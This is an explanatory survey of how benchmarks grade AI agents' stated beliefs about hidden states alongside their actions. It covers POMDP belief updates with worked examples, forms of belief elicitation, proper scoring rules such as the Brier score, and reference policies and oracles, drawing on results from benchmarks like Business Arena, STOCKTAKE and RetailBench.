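# Evaluating Agents' Stated Beliefs Alongside Their Actions in Benchmarks

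## Hidden states, beliefs and actions: the background

Benchmarks for AI agents are standard tests that give an agent a task and score the result. In a few of them, the designers also require the agent to write down what it believes about the parts of the situation it cannot see, and they grade that statement alongside the action the agent then takes. They do this to find out why an agent did badly. It may have misread its situation, or read it correctly and still chosen badly, and a score for the result alone does not distinguish the two.

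In *Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026), an agent runs a simulated shop that buys from suppliers and sells to other businesses across borders. The agent never sees true demand or its competitors' intentions. It sees festival calendars, search-trend data that lag behind the market, early signs of market events that may turn out false, and its own sales, and it has to pay for stock before it learns whether the stock will sell. If the shop loses money, the agent may have mistaken a rumour for a real surge in demand, or it may have doubted the rumour, said so in its notes, and bought the stock anyway. Both could produce the same final net worth, so Pan and colleagues consider even a meaningful final score too coarse to explain why an agent succeeded or failed.

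An agent that reads evidence poorly needs a different repair from one that has the right probabilities but ignores them when it acts. *Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) proposes a repair for beliefs only, in which a separate program calculates the probabilities of the hidden facts and the language model sees those probabilities, but not the raw record of events, when it picks an action. That should help the first kind of agent. It offers much less to the second, whose developers would need to change how it turns an estimate into a choice. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026), a supply-chain benchmark that grades beliefs and costs on the same runs, uses the standard technical terms, calling the forming of beliefs "state estimation" and the choice of actions "control".

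### Agents, episodes and policies

A language model is a program that takes a passage of text and generates a continuation. A language-model agent is a language model running in a loop with software that carries out what it writes. On each turn, the software gives the model a text of what has happened so far, the model writes a reply, and the software finds an action in that reply, such as an order for 40 units, and executes it. The software then adds the environment's response to the text for the next turn. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI agent more broadly, as an AI that can plan towards goals, adapt over several steps with uncertain outcomes, and interact with its environment with little or no human oversight.

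An episode is one complete run of a task, from the first observation to the final score. In *Business Arena*, an episode begins with a setup phase, in which the agent declares what kind of shop it will run and may buy some initial stock. On each simulated day that follows, the agent can inspect the market, change prices, reorder or advertise before it chooses to advance the day. The simulation then updates buyers, competitors and shipments without the agent's input. Stock left over at the end counts towards the final score at a discount.

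An observation is what the environment shows the agent at one step, such as a sales figure or a freight quote. The hidden state consists of the facts that determine what an action will cost or earn but that the agent cannot observe directly. A policy is a rule that maps an agent's observations or belief to an action, such as "Restock to 80 units every Monday". A language model's behaviour under a fixed prompt is also a policy, although nobody can determine the rule by inspecting the model.

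Chattopadhayay and Halder make this last point precise. The history at step t is the sequence of actions and observations so far, h = (a₀, o₁, a₁, o₂, …, oₜ). One function turns h into a prompt, the model generates text from the prompt, and a second function extracts an action from the text or registers a failure if there is none. The agent's policy gives each action the probability that the generated text will yield it. Step-by-step reasoning and scratchpad memory change the prompt or the way the software reads the reply, but the agent still maps histories to actions, and it need not keep an explicit estimate of the hidden state. In this literature, "belief" means such an estimate and implies nothing about inner experience.

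### The partially observable Markov decision process

The standard mathematical description of acting on incomplete information is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, introduce it with a robot in an office building. The robot has a map, but its wheels slip and its sensors sometimes mistake a corridor for a corner, so it can never be quite sure where it is. Their POMDP has six parts, (S, A, T, R, Ω, O):

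- S is the set of states the world can be in, and A is the set of actions.
- T(s, a, s′) is the probability that the world moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s.
- R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward for taking action a in state s. A cost is a negative reward.
- Ω is the set of possible observations, and O(s′, a, o) is the probability of observing o when action a has led to state s′.

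The model also includes a prior, which gives the probability of each state before any observation arrives. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. "Partially observable" means that the agent receives the observation o but never the state s. The agent tries to maximize the expected sum of rewards, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

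The history keeps growing, so after 26 weeks of dashboards, a policy that maps histories to actions has an enormous number of possible inputs. To avoid this, the policy can take the posterior as its input instead. The posterior is the correct set of probabilities over hidden states given the prior and the observations so far, and it is computed with Bayes' rule.

### One update, worked through

Take a port that is either blocked or clear. The prior probability that it is blocked is 0.2. A report then describes the berth wait, the time ships spend waiting for a place to unload, as long or short. If the port is blocked, the report gives a long wait with probability 0.6. If the port is clear, it gives a long wait with probability 0.1. The report comes in, and the wait is long. There are two ways this could have happened:

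- The port is blocked and the wait is long: 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12.
- The port is clear and the wait is long: 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08.

The posterior for "blocked" is the blocked case's share of the total, 0.12/(0.12 + 0.08) = 0.6. One report has tripled the probability, but there is still a 0.4 chance that nothing is wrong. If the wait had been short, the same calculation would have given 0.08/(0.08 + 0.72) = 0.1.

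The answer equals the 0.6 in the description of the report by coincidence. That 0.6 is the probability of a long wait given a blocked port, whereas the posterior is the probability of a blocked port given a long wait. If the prior were 0.02, the report would be just as reliable, but the posterior would be only about 0.11.

Odds make repeated updates easier to follow. The prior odds of blocked to clear are 1 to 4. A report of a long wait is six times as likely from a blocked port as from a clear one, so it multiplies the odds by six, and they become 6 to 4. A second such report would multiply them by six again, to 36 to 4, or a probability of 0.9 that the port is blocked. This assumes that the port has not changed between reports and that the errors in the two reports are independent given the port's condition.

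Often the world does change between observations, sometimes because of what the agent did. The general update therefore has two steps. The agent first works out where its action and the world's own dynamics may have taken the state, then corrects for what it observed. In the notation of Kaelbling and colleagues, if b(s) is the old probability of state s, the new probability of state s′ is

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b).

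The sum is the prediction, the factor O is the correction, and the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Their own example has four squares in a row, numbered from the west, with a goal on the third. The other three look identical. A robot that is equally likely to be on any of those three tries to move east, which succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise sends it west. It stays put if a move would take it off the end of the row. When it does not see the goal after moving, its belief over the four squares goes from (0.333, 0.333, 0, 0.333) to (0.1, 0.45, 0, 0.45). After a second attempt, again without seeing the goal, its belief is (0.1, 0.164, 0, 0.736). The robot made the same observation twice but still learned a good deal about where it is, because it took account of its own movements. The prediction step is easy to forget. Chattopadhayay and Halder acknowledge that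 an earlier version of their algorithm omitted it, which produces a wrong posterior whenever the state can change.

### Why the posterior is enough

A sufficient statistic is a summary of data that keeps all the information in the data that is relevant to some purpose. Suppose two reports arrive while the state of the port stays the same. If the first is long and the second short, the probability of "blocked" goes from 0.2 to 0.6 to 0.4. If the short one comes first, it goes from 0.2 to 0.1 to 0.4. An importer who knows the final probability is 0.4 doesn't need to know which report came first to decide what to do now.

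Future rewards depend on future states and actions. By the Markov property, the past affects future states only through the present state, and the posterior already contains all the information the history gives about the present state. So if two histories lead to the same posterior, any plan has the same expected reward after either one, and a plan that is best after one is also best after the other. *A Simpler Model*, part of an online POMDP tutorial, credits this result to Åström and Striebel in 1965. The online textbook *Underactuated Robotics* separates the result into two claims. The posterior is sufficient for predicting the next state, and it is sufficient for control, because one can write the optimal policy as a function of the posterior and the time step.

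A single best guess leaves out how confident the agent is. "Probably blocked" could describe a posterior of 0.6 or 0.99, and an importer might reasonably split a shipment between two ports at 0.6 but avoid the blocked port altogether at 0.99. Kaelbling and colleagues make the same objection to summarising experience by the most probable state. A lost robot should perhaps stop and read a sign, but it can only decide to do so if its belief records how uncertain it is about its location.

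Once the posterior replaces the history, the agent can be divided into a state estimator and a policy. The state estimator takes the previous belief, the last action and the new observation and returns an updated belief. The policy takes that belief and returns an action. The estimator uses T and O but not R, so an examiner can check a belief about the port without knowing the penalty for a late shipment. The policy needs the rewards, and also T and O if it has to look several steps ahead, but an examiner can judge whether an action was sensible for a given belief without judging whether the belief was right. Paired grading of beliefs and actions relies on this division.

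Most language-model agents track beliefs and choose actions in a single stream of text. *Agent-BRACE* (Singh, Khan and colleagues, 2026) separates the two. One model maintains a list of claims about the environment, each labelled on a scale from "confirmed" to "unknown", and another chooses the action from the goal, that list and the latest observation. An ordinary agent keeps no such list, so an evaluator has to obtain its beliefs another way, usually by requiring the agent to write them down.

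The theory also assumes that the agent knows the model, meaning T, O and the rest. According to *A Survey of POMDP Solution Techniques*, computing the posterior and acting on it is optimal if the model is known, though finding the optimal policy is often computationally intractable. *PABU* (2026) notes that language-model agents in practice know neither the dynamics nor the ideal way to compress their history, so they act on the full text. The designer of a simulated port can look up the 0.6 and the 0.1, but an agent that has read only that "long waits often mean trouble" has to guess them, and it may reason without error from its guesses and still get the wrong posterior. Acting on the full text also creates a weakness that a Bayesian agent would not have. The best action is the same for the two port histories that end at 0.4, but Chattopadhayay and Halder argue that a language model will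 in general respond differently to them because they are different strings of words.

### Belief error and action error

Belief error is the loss caused by holding a belief that differs from the posterior. Action error is the loss caused by choosing an action other than the best one for the belief held. Suppose an importer should ship through a port as usual if the chance that it is blocked is 0.2, but not if it is 0.6. Two importers' agents both read the report of a long berth wait, ship through the port as usual, and face the same bill. The first agent dismisses the report as noise and stays at 0.2. Its order is right for that belief, so its loss is belief error. The second correctly arrives at 0.6 but ships as usual because it did so last week, so its loss is action error.

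A bad outcome alone does not show that an agent made either error. If the posterior probability of a blockage is 0.6, an agent that pays to avoid the port will find four times in ten that the port was clear and the money wasted, even though it made no mistake. An evaluation therefore has to compare the expected cost of each choice, given what the agent could have known. A wrong belief also does not always produce a loss. An agent that puts the probability at 0.7 may well place the same order as one that correctly puts it at 0.6. Mistakes can offset each other, as when an agent underestimates the risk of a blockage but habitually buys too much insurance.

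Actions that gather information make it harder to tell belief errors from action errors. Kaelbling and colleagues stress that a POMDP has no separate category for such actions, since every action may change the world and may also reveal something about it. Suppose an agent should have paid for an inspection of the port but didn't, and so acted without knowing that the port was blocked. Its belief may still be exactly the posterior for the observations it received. The mistake was the decision not to inspect, which is an action error, even though the agent's ignorance of the blockage may look like a belief error to someone reading the record afterwards.

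Both definitions refer to the belief an agent holds, but an evaluator sees only the belief the agent writes. The operative belief, the estimate that drives the action, may be different. If the agent that wrote 0.6 was in effect acting on 0.2, its order was a sensible response to a bad estimate, and an evaluator who relies on the written number would wrongly blame the order instead of the estimate.

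## What counts as a stated belief and how it is graded

To compare an agent's belief with its action, an evaluator first has to get the agent to report the belief, which researchers call elicitation. The form of the question affects what the agent reports. An agent that must describe a port as either "blocked" or "clear" cannot report a probability of 0.6, and an agent that writes a paragraph about its order may not mention the port.

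### Four forms of statement

The loosest form is a free-text rationale. In STOCKTAKE, the tool that places the weekly order has a required field for a few sentences of reasoning, and the simulation does not move to the next week until the agent fills it in. An agent might write, "Berth waits are up again, so I'm treating the port as congested and ordering early." Free text lets the agent name causes the designers never thought of, but it also lets the agent leave things out. If the rationale does not mention the port, the agent may believe the port is clear, or it may have found something else more worth writing about.

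A closed list of remaining possibilities is much stricter. In *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026), an agent lifts cups to find a red cylinder hidden under one of four. Before each action, it writes a line such as "Possible: cups 2, 4". If the agent has lifted cups 1 and 3 without finding the cylinder, that line is exact. "Possible: cup 4" would be too narrow, because it rules out a cup the evidence allows, and "Possible: all" would be too wide.

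*When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to faulty circuits. The agent starts with six possible faults: a dead battery, an open switch, and an open or shorted connection at either of two resistors. A reading that shows current in the main line rules out the battery and the switch. A second reading, which shows no current through the first resistor, leaves two possibilities: the first resistor is open or the second is shorted. A program works out the correct list after every reading and compares it with the agent's. The grading can require an exact match or give partial credit, calculated as the number of faults on both lists divided by the number on either. With partial credit, an agent that answers "first resistor open or first resistor shorted" scores 1/3, because the two lists name three faults in total and share one.

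A list of possibilities cannot show that one is more likely than another. This matters little in the cups task, where lifting a cup reveals what is under it and the remaining cups are equally likely. In the port example, a long berth wait never rules out a clear port, so the exact list would be "blocked, clear" every week, whether the posterior was 0.01 or 0.99.

Certainty words are a compromise between prose and numbers. Singh and colleagues give each claim about a text-based game one of seven labels: confirmed, almost certain, probable, possible, unlikely, doubtful or unknown. A claim might read, "The key is in the kitchen drawer: probable." These labels can be used even when nobody could list the world's possible states in advance, and the gradations seem to help the agent. When Singh and colleagues reduced the seven labels to "confirmed" and "unknown", the average success rate of their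 larger model fell from 79.3% to 65.3%. But the claims can be inconsistent with each other. An agent can call both the drawer and the table "probable" for the same key, and if "probable" means 0.75, the two probabilities add up to 1.5.

The fourth form is a numerical distribution, such as "blocked 0.6, clear 0.4". In *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a price-negotiation benchmark, the agent reports beliefs about its counterpart's reservation price, urgency and bargaining stance, none of which it can observe. A distribution is the only one of the four forms that an evaluator can compare directly with a posterior. But the designers must list the hypotheses beforehand, and the agent must produce meaningful numbers.

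Some researchers add a multiple-choice question to the record of the episode and read off the probability the model gives each option as its next word, rather than asking it to write a number. This avoids the problem of models writing "80%" by default. But the method requires access to those probabilities, which many commercial providers restrict, and it measures the model's answer to a question the agent did not face while acting.

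### The truth or the posterior

The evaluator can compare a stated belief with the actual hidden state, which the simulator has on record, or with the posterior, which is the probability of that state given the evidence. Suppose the posterior probability of a blocked port is 0.6, and the port turns out to be clear. An agent that honestly reported 60% scores poorly if graded against the actual state, while an agent that ignored the evidence and reported 0% scores perfectly. Grading against the posterior reverses this, because the first agent's report matches it exactly and the second's is far too low.

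For the cups task, Sin and colleagues consider a judge that sees where the cylinder is and scores a belief by its share of true claims. "Possible: cups 2, 4" gets 1/2, because one of the two cups is wrong. "Possible: cup 4" gets 1 if the cylinder is there and 0 if not. An agent that reports exactly what the evidence supports can therefore never get full marks, while an agent that guesses gets them half the time. Averaging over many episodes doesn't distinguish the two agents, because the guess also earns 1/2 on average.

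Grading against the posterior solves this, but it requires computing the posterior. That is possible in a simulator with known probabilities but rarely elsewhere. It also assumes that the agent had the same information used in the calculation.

Researchers use both the truth and a posterior as targets. *Measuring Belief Updates in Curious Agents* uses the truth, tracking the log-probability that a model assigns to the correct answer during a game of Twenty Questions. *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty* uses a posterior over an opponent's hidden cards in poker. Across 1,084 reports, the open model Llama-3.1-70B assigned the weakest class of hands a probability of 17%, while the posterior was 66%. It would have taken many hands to show such an error by comparing the reports with the cards actually dealt, because any single opponent either holds a weak hand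 or does not.

### Proper scoring rules

The truth can still serve as a fair target if the evaluator uses a suitable scoring rule. A scoring rule takes a reported distribution and the actual outcome and returns a number. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if a forecaster who thinks the outcome comes from distribution F gets the best expected score by reporting F. The rule is strictly proper if every other report gives a worse expected score. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) warns that some authors treat higher scores as better and others treat lower scores as better.

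The most common strictly proper rule in this literature is the Brier score, for which lower is better. For a yes-or-no question it is (r − y)², where r is the reported probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If the posterior is 0.6, the expected score of a report r is

0.6 × (1 − r)² + 0.4 × r² = 0.24 + (r − 0.6)².

The 0.24 comes from the uncertainty of the port and is the same whatever the agent reports. The second term is the penalty for reporting a belief that differs from the posterior.

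| Reported probability of "blocked" | Score if blocked | Score if clear | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

A report of 0% still gets a perfect score on a day when the port is clear, but it does badly on average. By contrast, a rule that penalizes the plain distance between report and outcome is improper, because the agent can do better by exaggerating. If the agent believes the probability is 0.6, reporting 0.6 gives an average penalty of 0.48, while reporting 1 gives 0.40.

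Grading reports against outcomes is noisy. A report of 0.6 has an expected score 0.09 better than a report of 0.3, but in any one episode the outcome favours either 0.6 by 0.33 or 0.3 by 0.27. The average gap would reach twice its standard error after about 43 independent episodes. An evaluator who knows the posterior can calculate the same 0.09 from a single report.

Scores also have to be compared with a baseline. Singh and colleagues turn their certainty words into numbers, from 1 for "confirmed" through 0.5 for "possible" to 0 for "unknown", and find that the average Brier score of the claims improves from 0.40 at the start of an episode to 0.28 after 14 steps. They describe 0.28 as well below the 0.25 of random chance, but it is higher, and an agent that labelled every claim "possible" would have done better, scoring 0.25. The conversion may be partly responsible, because it treats "unknown"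 as certainty that the claim is false, so a true claim with that label gets the worst possible score.

### Language models as graders

A program can check a list or a number, but free text requires a grader that can interpret it. The 200 episodes of STOCKTAKE contain 5,200 rationales, so another language model is the natural choice. Its prompt contains the agent's text, a fixed set of labels such as "port" and "supplier", and rules for applying them. The grader returns the labels it assigns to the text, and a program compares them with the simulator's record.

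A grader's simplest mistake is to react to keywords. "The port looks fine this week" mentions the port but doesn't express a belief that it is blocked. Precautions are harder to grade. An agent that writes "I'll keep routing around the port until waits settle" may believe that the port is blocked, or it may be continuing a policy adopted for an earlier reason. Deb and Krishnan instruct their grader to count neither benign mentions nor precautions, but a grader can still misapply the rule. Hedged statements are also difficult. "The port may be blocked" is a reasonable way to express a probability of 0.6, but a grader limited to yes or no has to round it. Two models with identical beliefs could then receive different labels because one writes more cautiously.

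The metric that follows can also leave out errors that the grader caught. Suppose the port is blocked in 8 of 26 weeks, and the evaluator reports the share of those 8 weeks in which the agent said so. An agent that writes "the port is blocked" every week scores 100%, even though it was wrong 18 times. To catch this, the evaluator also has to count false alarms in the clear weeks, which the published STOCKTAKE metrics do not do.

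Grading noise can also look like irrationality. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) uses a standard test of rational updating, the martingale property, which requires an agent's next belief to equal its current belief on average, given what it already knows. The port example satisfies it. Starting from 0.2, a long wait has probability 0.2 and would raise the belief to 0.6, and a short wait has probability 0.8 and would lower it to 0.1, so the average is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.2. But if a grader estimates the belief from the agent's prose with some random error, even a perfectly rational agent would fail the test. If the grader reads 0.7 when the agent believes 0.6, the next reading will tend to fall back, and the agent will seem to have overreacted and then corrected itself. The study tries to correct for this by using the previous belief estimate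 as a statistical instrument.

### Stated confidence when the agent acts

*Confident at the moment of action* (Joshi, 2026) avoids the grader by asking for probabilities. The model under test plays against a fixed program in a chess variant where a player wins by capturing whichever enemy piece secretly holds royal status. From the fourth turn on, each player can secretly move that status to another piece, and can do so again 15 moves later. Every turn, the model returns a move and a short list of squares, each with a probability that the opponent's royal piece is on it, and assigns the remaining probability to all other pieces. The software logs every transfer, so Joshi can check each report after the game.

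The main tests used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model. Joshi looked at captures where the model had put a probability of 0.5 or more on the square it captured. If those probabilities had been calibrated, meaning that events given a probability of 0.7 happen about 70% of the time, at least half of these captures should have hit the royal piece. In the first batch of games 0 of 22 did, and in a replication 1 of 40 did. The model's Brier score over all captures was about seven times as bad as that of a uniform guess over the opponent's remaining pieces, and the confident captures accounted for nearly all of the difference.

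It may not have been possible to know where the royal piece was. Once the rules stopped giving the answer away, none of the predictors Joshi tried reliably beat the uniform guess, including a tracker with full access to the game's internal state. The model can therefore be excused for not finding the piece, but it should have spread out its probabilities instead of being confident. Joshi also cautions that pieces are captured partly because they are exposed, and exposed pieces are less likely to be royal. A Bayesian agent would have allowed for this, because it can see which pieces are exposed, but the beliefs reported at captures are still an unrepresentative sample. When Joshi scored every turn instead, the reports were still worse than uniform, but by a much smaller margin.

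In 91 captures the model had named at least two candidate squares for the royal piece, and in 67 of those it took a piece on a square it had not named. This mismatch between stated beliefs and actions does not show that the moves were bad, because taking an undefended rook is often good chess wherever the royal piece is. In one game the model assigned 70% and 20% to two squares and nothing to a third, captured a piece on the third for tactical reasons, and won because that piece was royal. A benchmark that recorded only results would count this as a success.

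Four other configurations did better on confident captures, ranging from 2 of 14 for GPT-5 mini to 4 of 8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the samples are too small to rank most of them. The study also shows a practical drawback of asking for a distribution every turn. The share of Flash-Lite's replies that contained both a valid move and a valid distribution fell from 85.6% in its first 25 moves to 47.8% in the next 25. In ordinary chess with the same reply format, it fell only to 65.7%. An evaluator who scores only the readable replies therefore has less data from later in the episode.

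### How reports move as evidence arrives

Belief updating is easier to study when the model takes no action. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) gave seven open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters one piece of evidence at a time and read their beliefs from the probabilities they assigned to multiple-choice options. It rotated the order of the options to cancel any preference for a particular letter. The models come from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, which are about two years old, so the sizes of their errors are weak evidence about current frontier systems.

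In the simplest test, the model sees 100 flips of a biased coin. The correct estimate after t flips is (1 + number of heads)/(2 + t), so six heads in eight flips should give 0.7. All the models' estimates generally moved in the right direction, but those of the smaller models often stayed too close to 0.5, while those of the larger models frequently overshot towards 0 or 1.

A second test separates two beliefs that are easy to confuse. The model receives 50 film ratings by an unknown user and has to say which of four types the user belongs to and how the user would rate one further film. Samanta and colleagues measured the distance from the Bayesian answer as half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, on a scale from 0 to 100. From the smallest Llama model to the largest, the distance fell from 61 to 45 for the user's type but rose from 28 to 53 for the new rating. For the Qwen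 models, between 3 and 32 billion parameters, it fell from 61 to 47 for the type and rose from 37 to 66 for the rating. Some gap was inevitable because the Bayesian calculation used each type's full distribution of ratings, while the models received only averages. That difference does not obviously explain why the larger models got better at the type but worse at the rating.

This gap is between a belief about a cause and a belief about its consequence, so it differs from a knowing-doing gap, which involves an action. An agent could likewise assign the right probability to a port being blocked but misjudge how late its shipment will be. If a benchmark measures only the belief about the port, the resulting bad order will look like an action error, even though the order was sensible given when the agent expected the shipment to arrive.

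*Seeing Isn't Believing* (Wang, Leong et al., 2026) studies agents that take actions in ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation. Some agents saw a knife on a table and then went off to look for a knife. This kind of neglect appeared in 77% of failed episodes and 7% of successful ones among agents fine-tuned on example solutions, and in 70% and 7% among agents trained by reinforcement learning.

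To find out what the agents believed, Wang and colleagues added a yes-or-no question to the record, such as whether the key is in the box, and measured how strongly the model leaned towards each answer. They then subtracted how strongly it leaned when asked the same question without the record. In 100 cases of neglect, the agents had no strong view before they acted. After acting but before seeing the result, they leaned towards the wrong answer. When the result contradicted them, they shifted only slightly and still leaned towards the wrong answer. Wang and colleagues call this belief inertia.

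They then added a correct description of the environment to the record. The measured beliefs switched to the correct side and the success rate rose markedly. They conclude that the agents were already able to act well and that the failure to update was the main obstacle. This conclusion covers only these cases, which they had selected because the agent's reasoning did not reflect what it had just seen. A description of the true state may also help the agent choose its next step by supplying facts beyond the corrected belief. The poker study also uses the phrase "belief inertia", but to mean that Llama's beliefs changed by a nearly fixed amount however strong the evidence was.

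### Coherence and the wording of the question

All of these results depend on how the researcher asked. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measures that dependence without needing the truth or a posterior. It tests whether a model's probabilities are coherent, meaning that a single probability distribution could have produced them all. A Dutch book is a set of bets that makes money whatever happens, and Bruno de Finetti proved that one exists exactly when the probabilities are incoherent.

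Andrews and Sarkar measure incoherence as the largest guaranteed profit per unit staked. In one of their examples, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 that a stock's return would fall in one range, 0.3833 that it would fall in the neighbouring range, and 0.8167 that it would fall in either. The first two add up to only 0.7833. Someone who treats these probabilities as prices can buy a third of a unit of each separate bet, sell a third of a unit of the combined bet, and keep about 0.011 regardless of the return.

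Fifteen models answered 14 related questions about each of 100 stock-date pairs. The average profit ranged from 0.002 to 0.199 across models. Accuracy varied far less, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216. More coherent models tended to be more accurate, but coherence and accuracy are different properties. For example, a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent but inaccurate.

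Andrews and Sarkar then varied the prompt for the most coherent of the 15, the open model GPT-OSS-120B. When they asked all 14 questions together instead of one at a time, the incoherence almost vanished. Asking about an event and its opposite in the same prompt also reduced it, while pairing loosely related events increased it. Instructions on how to make a forecast increased it too, as did irrelevant remarks, such as one that the user's phone battery was at 70%. These remarks raised the incoherence by at most about tenfold. Across five repetitions, 95% of the answers were identical, so randomness in the replies was not the main cause.

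They tested these prompts on one model and one kind of forecast, so the effect may well differ in size for beliefs about ports or chess pieces. Still, a benchmark that asks about each hidden factor separately could record different beliefs from one that asks about them all at once, even with the same model at the same point in the same episode. The evaluator's choice of prompt can therefore affect which stated belief the action is compared with.

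## Reference policies and what each is allowed to know

Grading an agent's belief about the port shows whether the agent was right, but not how much a mistake hurt its result. To measure that, an evaluator runs another policy on the same episode and compares the results. What the comparison means depends on the information the other policy uses. If it uses facts the agent never received, part of the agent's shortfall comes from lacking those facts, and the agent may have done nothing wrong.

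The table lists six kinds of reference policy, ordered roughly from least to most information. The human baseline is hard to place in this order because a person sees what the agent sees but also brings experience that nobody has measured.

| Reference | Information it uses | What the agent's distance from it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Floor policy | Visible facts such as stock on hand, but no evidence about the hidden state | Whether responding to the evidence paid off |
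| Belief-conditioned reference | The agent's stated belief, right or wrong | Action error, if the agent acts on the belief it states |
| Fair oracle | The agent's observations, with correct reasoning from them | Belief error and action error together |
| Human baseline | The agent's observations and the person's own experience | Skill relative to that person |
| Privileged oracle | Hidden facts that the agent never receives | Missing information, belief error and action error together |
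| Hindsight optimum | Everything that happened in the episode, including later events | The same mixture, plus luck |

Suppose an agent reads the report of a long berth wait, puts the probability of a blocked port at 0.2 when the correct estimate is 0.6, and ships as usual. A floor policy also ships as usual, because it ignores the report. The belief-conditioned reference takes the agent's 0.2 as given and makes the same choice, so the agent has made no action error. The fair oracle calculates 0.6 and avoids the port. A privileged oracle looks up whether the port is blocked today, and the hindsight optimum also accounts for whether it will clear before the ship arrives.

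The belief-conditioned reference needs a belief precise enough to determine an action, and "probably blocked" is often too vague. In a task with many steps, the evaluator must also specify how the belief changes with new evidence, because the best order today depends on what the agent expects to learn next week.

### Floors and human baselines

The floor policy "Restock to 80 units every Monday" takes account of the stock on the shelf but not of news about ports or suppliers. An agent that finishes below this floor would have done better to follow the rule. Its beliefs may still have been accurate, since it may have paid more for protection than the disruption would have cost. Finishing above the floor is only limited evidence of skill, because the agent may also have ignored the news and settled on a better number than 80.

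In *Failing to Explore* (2026), simple explore-then-exploit policies outperformed language models on every task and with every budget of attempts. In a search for the highest point of a hidden landscape, for example, the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct often settled on a local peak early and spent most of its remaining attempts nearby. The simple policies learn from what they observe, so they are not strictly floors. They are a fairer comparison than the maximum possible reward, which the study uses to scale every score but which a player could not know in advance.

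A human baseline is a reference that doesn't have to be computed. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), language models ran a simulated vending machine business, starting with $500. The human baseline was one person with no prior knowledge of the task, who did the same job for five hours through a chat interface and finished with a net worth of $844.05. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,217.93 over five runs, though its worst run ended at $476.

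One run cannot show how much human results vary, as Backlund and Petersson acknowledge. The human run was also shorter. It covered 67 simulated days, with sales until the end, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's sales stopped after 102 days on average, about 82% of the way through its runs. Above all, nobody knows how close the person came to the best possible result, or what the person believed about demand. The person's $844.05 therefore shows that the task is manageable, but does not help explain why a model fails. For the successor benchmark, Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page gives only an estimate by the developer, Andon Labs, that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000 in a simulated year. That estimate includes no individual decisions to compare with the agent's.

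### What a privileged oracle's lead contains

*RetailBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) computes a reference. Its agents run a simulated supermarket for 180 days, with 96 products and five possible suppliers for each. An agent can see every supplier's price but not the quality of its goods. Poor quality leads to returns and bad reviews, so the agent can infer quality from return rates and customer ratings, which it can look up.

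The oracle is a fixed set of rules that reads two things directly from the simulator: the quality scores and the hidden values that determine how each news event will affect demand and costs. For each product, it picks the supplier with the highest quality score and uses price only to break ties. It sets the price that earned the most in recent sales records and reorders when stock falls to about six days of expected sales. The oracle finished with a net worth of 131,510, while the best language model, GPT-5.5, finished with 24,351.

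Suppose an agent buys from a cheap supplier whose goods are poor. The supplier may have been new, with no returns on record, so the agent could not have known. The agent may have seen a high return rate but failed to infer that the goods were bad. Or it may have written "this supplier's quality is poor" in its notes and ordered anyway because of the price. In all three cases the oracle buys from the better supplier, and its lead over the agent grows by the same amount. Adding more episodes would give a more precise estimate of the lead but would not show which explanation was right.

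Zhang and colleagues partly address this by checking what the agents looked up. GPT-5.5 had consulted every category of evidence they considered necessary before 96.9% of its orders and price changes, so a failure to look is unlikely to explain most of its choices. Across all the language-model runs, agents chose the cheapest supplier for 55.6% of order lines and the best one for 21.5%. They may have failed to infer quality from the returns, or inferred it correctly but given too much weight to price. Distinguishing these explanations would require a graded belief about each supplier's quality.

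The oracle's lead also includes differences unrelated to hidden facts. The oracle has no prompt to fill and no memory to manage, and it acted on 38 products a day, whereas the language models in the main comparison acted on fewer than eight. Zhang and colleagues also state that the oracle is not optimal. It had 122 days with at least one product out of stock, compared with 116 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro over the same period. A rule-based oracle therefore does not guarantee an upper limit on the combined cost of an agent's errors, as an optimal policy with the same privileged information would.

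### Hindsight optima

A hindsight optimum also uses events that happened after the agent chose. *AIM-Bench* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) uses one for an inventory task in which both customer demand and delivery times are random. After the episode, a program calculates from the actual demand and delivery dates how much the agent should have ordered each time. The score is the square root of the sum of squared differences between the agent's orders and the calculated ones.

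This distance can reveal differences that cruder measures miss. GPT-4.1 and Qwen-2.5-72B ran out of stock about equally often, in 25.0% and 25.6% of periods, but their distances were 467 and 608. But even a perfect decision-maker would usually have a distance above zero. Suppose demand is equally likely to be 10 or 30, and running short costs far more than holding spare stock. The best order is 30, yet half the time demand turns out to be 10, and the order is 20 units above the hindsight optimum.

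The measure also scores an order 20 units too large the same as one 20 units too small, although their costs may be very different. DeepSeek-V3's orders were closer to the hindsight optimum than Qwen-2.5-72B's, but its average cost was higher (794 versus 649). DeepSeek-V3 ran out of stock in 54% of periods.

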